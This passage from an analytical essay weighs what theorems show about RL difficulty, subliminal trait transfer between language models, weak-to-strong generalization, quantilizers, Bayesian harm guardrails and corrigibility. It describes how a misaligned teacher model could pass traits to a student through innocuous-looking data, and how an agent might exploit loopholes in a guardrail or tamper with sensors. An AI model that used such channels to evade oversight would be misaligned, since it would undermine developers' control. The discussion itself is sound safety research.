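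They used four measures of success. The rank correlation shows whether a bound orders environments by difficulty. The median ratio is the factor by which the bound typically misses the measured number. The AUROC is the chance that the bound is lower for an environment PPO solved than for one it did not solve. The accuracy is how often the bound correctly predicts whether PPO will succeed, with the best possible cut-off. The results for PPO were:

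| Bound | Rank correlation | Median ratio | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 0.57 | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.78 | 72% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.78 | 75% |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 20 | 0.68 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.92 | 86% |
| DQN's measured timesteps, for comparison | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.84 | 85% |

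The effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty for PPO about as well as an actual run of DQN does. The bound based on the number of states is typically closer to the measured value, but it is a poor guide to which environments are harder. As in the tests of generalization measures, the tighter bound tracks the quantity less well. For DQN, the effective horizon also has the highest rank correlation (0.74), but its advantage in predicting success almost disappears, with 86 percent accuracy against 85 percent for both the covering length and the planning window. Always predicting success would be right 75 percent of the time.

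The effective horizon is exact for GORP, and Laidlaw and colleagues also bound the timesteps of two GORP variants that more closely resemble PPO and DQN. None of these bounds covers PPO or DQN themselves, so the good results for those two algorithms go beyond what anyone has proved.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their bound on BRIDGE, where they had also found the property of random play that the bound is based on. A better test is to change the environments or the training procedure afterwards. They made 77 new versions of the 33 gridworlds by adding intermediate rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged (*reward shaping*). The effective horizon depends on the rewards, so it can be used to predict how much these changes should speed up or slow down learning.

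Laidlaw and colleagues call these predictions accurate, which seems generous. The correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did worse for PPO (0.20) but much better for DQN (0.70). The three remaining bounds ignore rewards and so imply no change. That prediction was typically off by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, compared with 2.4 and 12 for the effective horizon. The effective horizon therefore gives some information about which changes help most, but its predictions of their size are much too large or too small.

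In another test, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from a policy that had already learned from human play or from a similar environment. They recalculated the effective horizon for 82 environments, using this policy in place of random play, and report that it accurately predicted the effect of starting from the learned policy. The worst-case, state-counting and planning-window bounds cannot predict this effect because they do not depend on the starting policy, and the covering length gave wildly inaccurate predictions.

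### When the environment is random

The effective horizon applies only to deterministic environments. GORP produces a fixed sequence of actions, which can fail if the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the BRIDGE environments random by giving the agent a 25 percent chance at every step of repeating its previous action. GORP solved only 26 of the 155, while PPO solved 96 and DQN 76.

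The property behind the theory held up better in the altered environments than the algorithm did. In more than half of them, choosing the action with the highest average reward when followed by random play still achieved at least 95 percent of the best possible return. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues therefore designed SQIRL, an algorithm that also explores randomly but uses a neural network to estimate these averages for states it has never visited. They proved a bound that grows exponentially only in a version of the effective horizon, provided the network predicts well on new data from the same distribution.

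SQIRL solved 69 environments. It succeeded in 85 percent of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed. The number of timesteps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was 0.48. Of six full-length Atari games, SQIRL beat both PPO and DQN in three and lost to both in two.

This supports the idea that all three algorithms succeed for similar reasons, but it is weaker evidence about the bound, because the figures compare the algorithms with one another rather than with the theorem. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues also tuned SQIRL's lookahead and number of episodes separately for each BRIDGE environment, so its success there is not a forecast. Forecasting with the effective horizon requires a complete map of the environment, which nobody could make for conversations between a language model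 and its users.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers. A second copy of the same model, the student, was trained on these sequences and then often named the owl as its favourite animal. This matters for alignment because a misaligned teacher could influence a student through data that look harmless.

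Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher takes a small step Δ. Its outputs on any given inputs then change by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η depends on the step size. We can compare the two directions by taking their inner product:

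Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

An inner product is negative only if two directions are more than 90 degrees apart. The student therefore moves either towards the teacher or at a right angle to the teacher's step. If the teacher's step was a gradient descent step on some loss, such as its error on a classification task, then to a first approximation the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any inputs, even ones unrelated to the task.

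For example, suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects the trait. The teacher raises the first weight by 0.1. If the student has to match an output equal to the sum of the weights, it raises both by 0.05 and acquires half of the teacher's change in the trait. If the output depends only on the second weight, the teacher's output has not changed, so the student learns nothing. If the student starts with larger weights than the teacher did, it may have to lower both to match the teacher's sum, which moves it away from the trait.

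The theorem therefore settles whether transfer can happen but not how much there will be, as Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. It also does not rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues did not find such transfer, and many people took shared starting weights to be necessary, but the theorem shows only that they guarantee a step in a direction that does not weaken the trait.

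### Testing the theorem on digits

A small image classifier is a cleaner test than a language model because it uses no words that could convey meaning. Cloud and colleagues designed an experiment using a network with ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without training on any digit images or labels.

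In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with three extra outputs and 100 random seeds. The students classified 55.3 percent of digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10 percent. Training took about 300 steps, so the one-step theorem did not guarantee this result. To see whether the same mechanism was operating, Kitkana and Arora compared each of the student's gradients with the gradient for classifying digits.

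The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (where 1 would mean the same direction), but the cosine was positive in 78 percent of steps. Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each step that would improve digit classification. Accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, although the student learned to match the extra outputs as well as before. A slight alignment that persisted through training was enough to account for the effect. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since accuracy might easily have stayed high if the student had learned about digits in some other way.

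Madl used the theory to forecast a student's accuracy from the cosine between its first step and the teacher's whole movement during training, which can be calculated before the student is trained. Across 54 kinds of noise, this cosine had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's eventual accuracy. The size of the first step, a simpler predictor, had a correlation of −0.36. Without changing the formula further, Madl then predicted accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, with an average error of 5.9 percentage points. Madl had expected one of the five, high-frequency noise, to transfer very little, but the formula gave an accuracy of 81.5 percent and the student reached 82.5 percent.

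The same calculation implied that students would learn nothing useful from teachers with different starting weights, and those students performed at chance. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also found that transfer in this setting required the same starting weights. It extended the derivation to many steps, where the guarantee weakens because the weights drift and the teacher's training examples interact, although part of the update still favours the trait.

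### Does transfer require a shared start?

For language models, the answer appears to be no. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models, training students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They varied the random weights that pretraining started from, and the order or choice of the pretraining data. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any student in a control group, and measured the increase among those students.

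| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median increase | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Pretraining data only (in Pythia, its order) | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
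| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Pythia and OLMo models could influence each other despite their different architectures. Tang and colleagues note that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at modelling language.

Only the first row satisfies the theorem's assumption that the two models have identical weights when the teacher's extra training begins. Models that start from the same random weights but are pretrained on different data no longer have identical weights by then. The theorem would lead one to expect the large effect in the first row. The smaller effects in the other rows contradict the popular claim that a shared start is necessary, but not anything Cloud and colleagues proved.

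Even the advantage of a teacher and student sharing a base model depends on the kind of training. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the student acquired more from the different model than from a teacher based on its own model. This is a less pure case of subliminal learning, because the probabilities include those of animal names. When they removed the names from the training objective in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

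### How much transfer?

The amount of transfer also depends on details that the theorem doesn't cover. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues studied *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on the rank. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. They concluded in June 2026 that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

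By November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) had given a different explanation. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. With a suitable rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all of its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, however, training all of the weights also produced strong transfer.

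Explicit penalties on the size of the student's update usually made the teacher's preference transfer more strongly, though one might expect them to protect the student. Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favours simple solutions, and that adopting the preference is a simple way to fit the teacher's numbers.

These results are all compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that a small step does not lead away from the teacher. This is its main weakness as a prediction, because a developer who knew the theorem could not have predicted from it whether a student would name cats 3 percent or 87 percent of the time, or whether adding a penalty would help.

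Two rival accounts of subliminal learning both predict that transfer should work best between copies of one model, so we cannot use that result to decide which account is right. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the teacher model to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. This implies better transfer within one model because each model represents concepts differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) implies the same because it treats the teacher as essentially a random network that only a student with the same weights can decode.

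Blank and colleagues can predict which traits will transfer, which the theorem cannot do. They tested 16 animals by adding each animal's vector directly to the original model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect correlated at 0.75 with the student's later preference, and the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer. The theorem was a better guide to whether transfer requires an adaptive optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight. Blank and colleagues concluded that it does, whereas the theorem concerns plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both obtained transfer with plain gradient descent once they used a much larger learning rate and, in Feng and colleagues' case, enough distinct examples.

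### How much a student can improve on its teacher

In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. OpenAI researchers reported the effect in 2023, and a theorem about the size of the improvement followed a few months later.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by Charikar and colleagues, proves that

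student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Both errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the *misfit* is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's after training. The gain is therefore at least as large as the misfit. The student's failure to reproduce some of the teacher's labels is a sign that it has improved on them, even though developers normally want a model to fit its training labels.

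The proof treats each function as a point and the set of functions the student can represent as a region. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest to the teacher. The theorem assumes that the truth lies inside the region (realizability) and that the region is *convex*, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in it is also in it. Under these conditions, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the same reasoning as Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

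Suppose that three paraphrases of an answer all deserve a score of 0.6, and a weak teacher model scores them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. A student that can only give paraphrases the same score fits the teacher's scores best by giving all three the average, 0.7. The teacher's average squared error is 0.037 and the student's is 0.010. The gain of 0.027 exactly equals the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's.

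Suppose instead that the paraphrases do differ in quality and the weak model's scores were right. The student still gives each a score of 0.7 and the misfit is still 0.027, but the student is now worse than its teacher by that amount. The two cases differ only in whether the student can represent the true scores, so a developer who does not know those scores cannot tell which case applies.

Small violations of realizability can also matter. Suppose that the teacher's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is 0.2 and that the student typically disagrees with the teacher by 0.1. If the truth lies inside the student's region, the student's typical error is at most 0.173. If the nearest function in the region is instead 0.05 away from the truth, the same geometric argument shows only that the student's error is at most 0.279, a limit higher than the teacher's error. In this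 example, the argument guarantees an improvement only if the student can represent the truth to within 0.0125. Charikar and colleagues have a second theorem for students that cannot represent the truth exactly and learn from a finite number of examples.

Convexity is also a strong assumption. It holds if the developers train only a linear last layer on top of fixed features, but usually not if they train all the weights of a neural network. Without it, the student that best matches the teacher can be less accurate than the teacher. For example, a student might only be able to give an answer a score of 0.6 or 0.9. If the right score is 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.8, the student chooses 0.9 because it is closer to the teacher's score. The student's error is then 0.3, while the teacher's is 0.2.

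Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. They also weakened the convexity assumption. If developers train a weighted average of k strong models instead of a single one, a similar relation between gain and misfit holds for classification, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. This assumption about the student is more realistic, but most people don't train models this way.

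Comparing gain with misfit in an experiment would test whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the task at hand. The result could not contradict the theorem, because the two quantities must be equal for a linear last layer that can represent the truth and is trained on plenty of data, as they were for the paraphrases. The test is still useful because developers can measure the misfit without correct labels. They could check the relation on tasks with known answers, then use the misfit to estimate the gain on tasks that nobody can mark. But the assumptions might hold for the first kind of task and fail for the second, as they failed when the paraphrases differed in quality.

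### Comparing the predictions

| | Effective horizon | Subliminal learning theorem | Weak-to-strong theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the prediction come before the data? | Not in the main comparison, since the idea came from BRIDGE | Yes, for Madl's forecasts on digits | Not for the existence of a gain |
| Could it have failed? | Yes, and it did poorly on the size of reward-shaping effects | Yes, for the mechanism on digits; hardly, for the amount of transfer in language models | Only through a failure of its assumptions |
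| Did rival theories predict the same? | Mostly not, though one did better on reward shaping with DQN | Yes, for the advantage of a shared model | Other accounts could also predict a gain, but the theorem gives a minimum size |
| Did it hold outside its assumptions? | Largely, for PPO and DQN; random environments needed a new algorithm | On digits, over many steps; in language models, a shared start was helpful but not necessary | With averages of models, approximately; if the student cannot represent the truth, a gain can become a loss |

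The effective horizon has the best record of predicting results where its assumptions don't hold. Nobody has proved that it applies to PPO, but it ranks environments by their difficulty for PPO better than any of the older bounds. A researcher could reasonably use it to explain why one deterministic environment is harder than another, but not to estimate how much a change in the rewards will help.

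Madl's forecasts come closest to meeting all the conditions for a convincing test. They preceded the training runs, one of them contradicted Madl's own expectation, and simpler measures failed to predict the results. But they concern a small network that learns from noise, with extra outputs that researchers added for the experiment. Madl found that in pretrained language models, preferences for particular words could pass between models regardless of their starting weights, so the same calculation did not reliably predict this transfer. A developer who used it to screen training data for a language model could get a reassuring result and still train a student that acquires the trait.

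## Can a theorem certify that a system is safe, or that no method can make it so?

A failed certificate can do much more harm than a failed prediction, which wastes an experiment, because the certificate may have led people to deploy a system they would otherwise have kept back. In the simplest proposals for certifying AI systems, the theorem takes a few lines and nearly all of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

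### Sampling from a trusted distribution

An optimizer picks the action with the highest proxy reward, however strange. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder alternative called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human might take, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

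A quantilizer picks each action in the top fraction 1/q times as often as the base distribution would, and never picks the rest. So if harm is never negative,

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × harm(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × harm(a)

where D(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a under the base distribution and the quantilizer. The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The proxy reward does not appear anywhere, so the bound holds however badly the designers chose it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also sets out Taylor's converse. If hidden harms can be arbitrarily large, no strategy that makes some action 1/q times as likely has a better guarantee than the quantilizer.

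Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can return an answer only if at least one of its n draws produced that answer, which happens with probability at most n times the answer's probability under the reference policy. Best-of-100 therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Suppose the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 actions, which might be acceptable for a system that acts ten times. Over 100,000 actions, the bounds sum to 10, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound on each action is tight, so better mathematics would not help. If all the disastrous actions are in the top 1 percent, the risk per action is exactly one in 10,000, and 100,000 independent actions will almost certainly include a disaster. To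 keep the total risk below 1 percent, the base distribution's risk would have to be at most one in a billion per action. Showing that by testing, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three billion samples without a disaster.

Even the sum of 10 assumes that the base distribution stays equally safe in every situation the quantilizer reaches. Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the base distribution takes each of them one time in a hundred, so that it causes the disaster once in a million attempts. If the proxy ranks these actions highest, a quantilizer that chooses one action at a time will take all three on every attempt. A quantilizer that ranks complete three-action plans will do so at most once in 10,000 attempts, but complete plans are harder to sample and to judge.

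*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model as the base distribution, trained on human text and prompted to describe what a good person would do. The output would be about as safe and capable as a good person's plan. To get more capable plans, developers could lower q, which weakens the guarantee, or prompt for someone exceptionally able. Changing the prompt leaves q the same but replaces the base distribution with one whose risk nobody has measured. In an unlikely enough sample, the model might even be imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant biologist.

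Carey also examined the condition that harm is never negative. If unforeseen effects can be good as well as bad, a base distribution can have an average effect of zero because half its actions do great good and the other half do equally great damage. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the damaging half. When hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, exactly imitating the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

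Carey then tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations on three simulated tasks. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. But the theorem's guarantee was a poor guide to where quantilizers would be worth using instead of plain imitation. They were substantially better than imitation only in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward and the proxy rewards leaning, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that task. In Video Pinball, the one task where the guarantee applies, they did somewhat worse than imitation. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem limits hidden harm and doesn't guarantee an improvement. The trained networks also only approximated true quantilizers.

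### Asking the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tried to bound harm without a trusted distribution of actions. Their system maintains many theories of the world and updates the probability of each as observations arrive. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action, and a *guardrail* blocks the action if that probability is too high under any theory that is still plausible. They compare this to consulting a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows which, so an action is safe enough if even the most pessimistic member finds it so.

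The guardrail dismisses some theories, so the proof has to show that it will not dismiss the true one. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability does not increase on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a stock that nobody can expect to make money on, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its *prior*, the probability it had before any data. This holds even if the observations are not independent.

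The guardrail can therefore rank the theories by probability and ignore any that has less than a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those above it, as long as

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every time is then at most its highest risk under any remaining theory.

The experiments used a game in which an agent chooses among ten options. The rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten bits, and too high a reward causes an explosion. There are 1,024 patterns, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the guarantee becomes vacuous once α reaches 0.001. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was large, the agent earned more but often died, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous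 actions. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages the theories' predictions. Even a guardrail that knew the true pattern often failed when it allowed a 10 percent risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion.

A simpler theorem covers independent observations. The guardrail only has to find the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, and after enough observations, that theory's risk estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The theorem does not specify how many observations are needed, so developers could not tell whether they had made enough.

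Both theorems assume that the true theory is among those the system considers and has a prior above zero. This is the realizability assumption again, applied to a theory of the whole relevant world. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the result, argues that nobody can establish this assumption independently of the guarantee. Checking it for a system deployed in open-ended settings would require verifying that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who could do that would have little need for the theorem. The critique accepts the proofs and credits Bengio and colleagues with stating the assumption openly.

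The critique's further claim that there is no graceful degradation if the assumption fails is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the probability concentrates on whichever theories are closest to the truth in KL divergence. But a theory can be close in that sense and still be badly wrong about rare harm. Suppose the true risk of some accident is one in 1,000. A theory that puts it at one in a million has a divergence of 0.0059 from the truth. Another theory gives the correct risk for the accident but gives a fifty-fifty event a probability of 56 percent, for a divergence of 0.0073. If each theory is otherwise correct and observations of both events are equally common, the probability will concentrate on the first theory, which underestimates the risk of the accident a thousandfold.

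Some mistakes can't be detected from the data. For example, one theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the sensors record it, and the two agree until someone tampers with the sensors. The guardrail's caution is valuable here because, with a small enough α, it is very likely to keep both theories as long as the sensors work. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

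Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to avoid excessive caution, how to calculate the probabilities in practice, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* mentions the assumption only as "a sufficiently broad prior". It stresses the advantage that more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the ideal ones, so that safety would improve as systems became more powerful.

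*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replying to the critique, by proving a different theorem. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind a guardrail. Danger is measured by the ideal Bayesian estimate given the available data, not by what would happen in the world. The true theory therefore does not need to be on the list, but the theorem gives no guarantee about hazards that the data do not reveal. It also excludes misuse and honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation.

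The new theorem replaces the realizability assumption with the assumption that dangerous predictors are very rare among those that training could produce. The argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, while training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. If danger required 100 independent answers to be wrong in one particular direction, with even odds each time, the chance would be about 10^−30. But errors in trained networks are not independent. A language model that picks up a single preference from number sequences changes its answers to many questions at once, and a learned tendency to play down harm might also affect many answers. How rare dangerous predictors are is therefore an empirical question, and no one has measured it yet.

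### Loose proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers have used proofs as evidence of security for decades, and their proofs are conditional too. A *security reduction* is a procedure that would turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a mathematical problem that people believe is hard, such as factoring a large number. If the problem is hard, so is the attack. The reduction is tight if solving the problem this way takes about as much work as the attack, and loose if it takes much more.

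Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that loose reductions do not support the key sizes in use. For one signature scheme based on RSA, the original proof loses a factor equal to the number of times the attacker computes a certain function, which could be 2^60. A later proof reduces the loss to roughly the number of signatures the attacker sees, perhaps 2^30. At the time, experts estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit RSA key would take about 2^80 steps. With a key of that size, the first proof guarantees only that forging a signature takes at least 2^20 steps, or about a million, which a laptop can do in moments. The second guarantees 2^50, which is still within reach of ordinary hardware. Users would need keys of about 2,048 bits for the second proof to guarantee 2^80 steps, but people chose key sizes as if the reduction were tight.

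Defenders have several answers. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had urged cryptographers since the 1990s to state the loss so that users could choose larger keys or a scheme with a tighter proof, and they designed such a scheme themselves. A loose reduction also rules out design flaws that would make a scheme easy to break at every key size, because such a flaw would make the hard problem easy to solve. The looseness may also come from the proof rather than the scheme. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang obtained a tight proof for a similar scheme by adding one random bit to each message, and Koblitz and Menezes themselves doubted that this bit made much practical difference to security.

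Sometimes, though, the gap corresponds to a real attack. If a million people use the same scheme and an attacker only wants to break into any one account, guessing a key can be about a million times easier than the analysis for a single user implies. Sanjit Chatterjee, Menezes and Palash Sarkar described attacks of this kind in 2011. A loose bound doesn't show whether the gap reflects a real attack, and only further work on the particular scheme can settle that.

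The assumptions behind these cryptographic proofs have been tested in a way that most assumptions in alignment have not. Anyone can create a factoring problem by multiplying two primes, and can check a claimed solution by multiplying again. Many schemes rely on the same few problems, so attackers concentrate on them, and success brings fame or money. Surviving these attacks does not prove that an assumption is true. SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, relied on a problem that researchers had studied for about a decade before a 2022 attack broke the scheme in about an hour on a single processor core. But everyone could see that the attack worked and stop using SIKE.

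An outsider cannot quickly test the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare. It refers to a particular training process, which developers may change with the next model. A counterexample would be a predictor that is dangerous but looks safe, and nobody can quickly verify one. Different papers also make different assumptions, so no single assumption attracts much attention. Red-teamers constantly attack deployed models, but a successful jailbreak usually does not reveal which assumption of which theorem was false. Theorists could choose assumptions that outsiders could try to break on public examples, such as the stability of arguments in debate.

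### Bounds in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. A bound can supply one step in such an argument, but the assumptions need evidence of their own, and doubt about them adds to the risk:

probability of harm ≤ probability that the assumptions are false + bound if they are true

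Suppose a theorem limits the risk to one in 10,000 and the developers are 90 percent confident in its assumptions. The argument then supports a limit of about 10 percent on the total risk. Improving the theorem's limit to one in a million would hardly change that, while raising confidence in the assumptions to 99 percent would cut it to about 1 percent. To claim a total risk near one in 10,000, the developers would need to be about 99.99 percent sure of the assumptions. That much confidence is plausible for the arithmetic of a held-out test but not for a claim that some list of theories contains the truth.

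If a quantilizer and a guardrail each let through 1 percent of dangerous plans, together they let through one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. If the same unusual plans get past both, the combination may still let through 1 percent.

Within these limits, a theorem can make a safety case easier to check by replacing an untestable question with a testable one. For example, developers cannot test how an optimizer will exploit every flaw in a proxy, but the quantilizer bound lets them sample from the base distribution and look for disasters instead. About three million samples without a disaster would support a claim that the risk is at most one in a million, at least for disasters that the testers can recognize. Developers can then use the bound to calculate how many actions the system may take before the guarantee no longer holds.

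### The cost of agreeing on values

Lower bounds raise the opposite possibility, that some goals are out of reach for every method. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, who start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They agree if, with high probability, any two of them expect values for each objective that differ by at most ε. Even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any method of communication needs at least on the order of

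M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that developers should settle on a short list.

For 1,000 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula gives about 432,000 bits, ignoring the constant factor. That is 54 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The total becomes prohibitively large only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. The theorem cannot show whether human values require that many objectives.

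In online discussion of the result, one commenter objected that pretraining makes bits easy to obtain. Human values might be very complex and still be deducible almost entirely from the text a model was trained on, in which case developers would only have to point to them. Nayebi answered that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of hypotheses, that something must have resolved the same ambiguities during pretraining, and that the lower bound applies wherever the bits are acquired. The commenter agreed but noted that 30 trillion tokens contain about 10^15 bits, and that some bits are far easier to obtain than others.

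Both points are correct, and together they limit what the theorem implies in practice. The theorem counts bits without accounting for how hard they are to obtain. The scarce resource for developers is careful human judgement, and a lower bound on total communication does not show how much of it they need. The size of the training data also does not show that a model has learned what people value, since most of the bits in that data concern other things.

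Nayebi defends the model of ideal agents as a best case, since if agreement is hard even for them, it can only be harder for real people and machines. This holds for a fixed task, but the theorem's bound is for the worst possible task, and real tasks may be much easier. The bound grows in proportion to M because, in the worst case, progress on one objective does not help with another. In practice, agreement about honesty in medical advice probably helps with honesty in legal advice.

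A stronger lower bound replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of states a task can be in and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. For a task described by 100 yes-or-no features, D is about 10^30. This bound covers only agents who first establish common beliefs by a particular procedure, using messages in which each bit shifts the evidence by a limited amount. Nayebi also proves an upper bound, on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. It grows with D at the same rate as the lower bound, but with M = 1,000 objectives, N = 10 agents and ε = δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 10^21, so the two bounds match closely only for tasks with more than about 10^16 states.

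Nayebi uses an even larger number to illustrate the difficulty for agents with limited computing power. Two such agents with a single objective, common starting beliefs and a very loose standard of agreement might need around 10^(10^13) basic operations to behave almost like ideal reasoners. But this figure is only an upper bound for one protocol, and another protocol might need very few operations.

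Results about rare events provide better evidence. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a state with probability p, agents who learn by random sampling need on the order of 1/p samples to discover the difference. Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorem supports the narrower claim that random sampling will miss some rare states, where a proxy reward may be wrong. It does not show that a trained system will find and exploit those states, or that a directed search would miss them. Nayebi recommends such a search, aimed at the situations where failure would be worst.

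The short list Nayebi favours is for *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to people and access to the off-switch at the top and the task at the bottom. For two agents and five objectives, the first formula gives fewer than 100 bits. Such a small lower bound means only that this obstacle is absent, not that the goal is achievable.

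The corrigibility paper also proves an upper bound on the probability of a bad action when the system has learned its objectives imperfectly. If planning is perfect, the learned objectives are off by at most 0.001 per step, a bad action carries a penalty of 1, and the system discounts each future step by 1 percent, then the bound on a bad first action is 40 percent. After about 90 steps, the bound exceeds 100 percent. Even an error of 0.001 per step is therefore too large for this theorem to certify anything useful.

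### What an impossibility theorem leaves open

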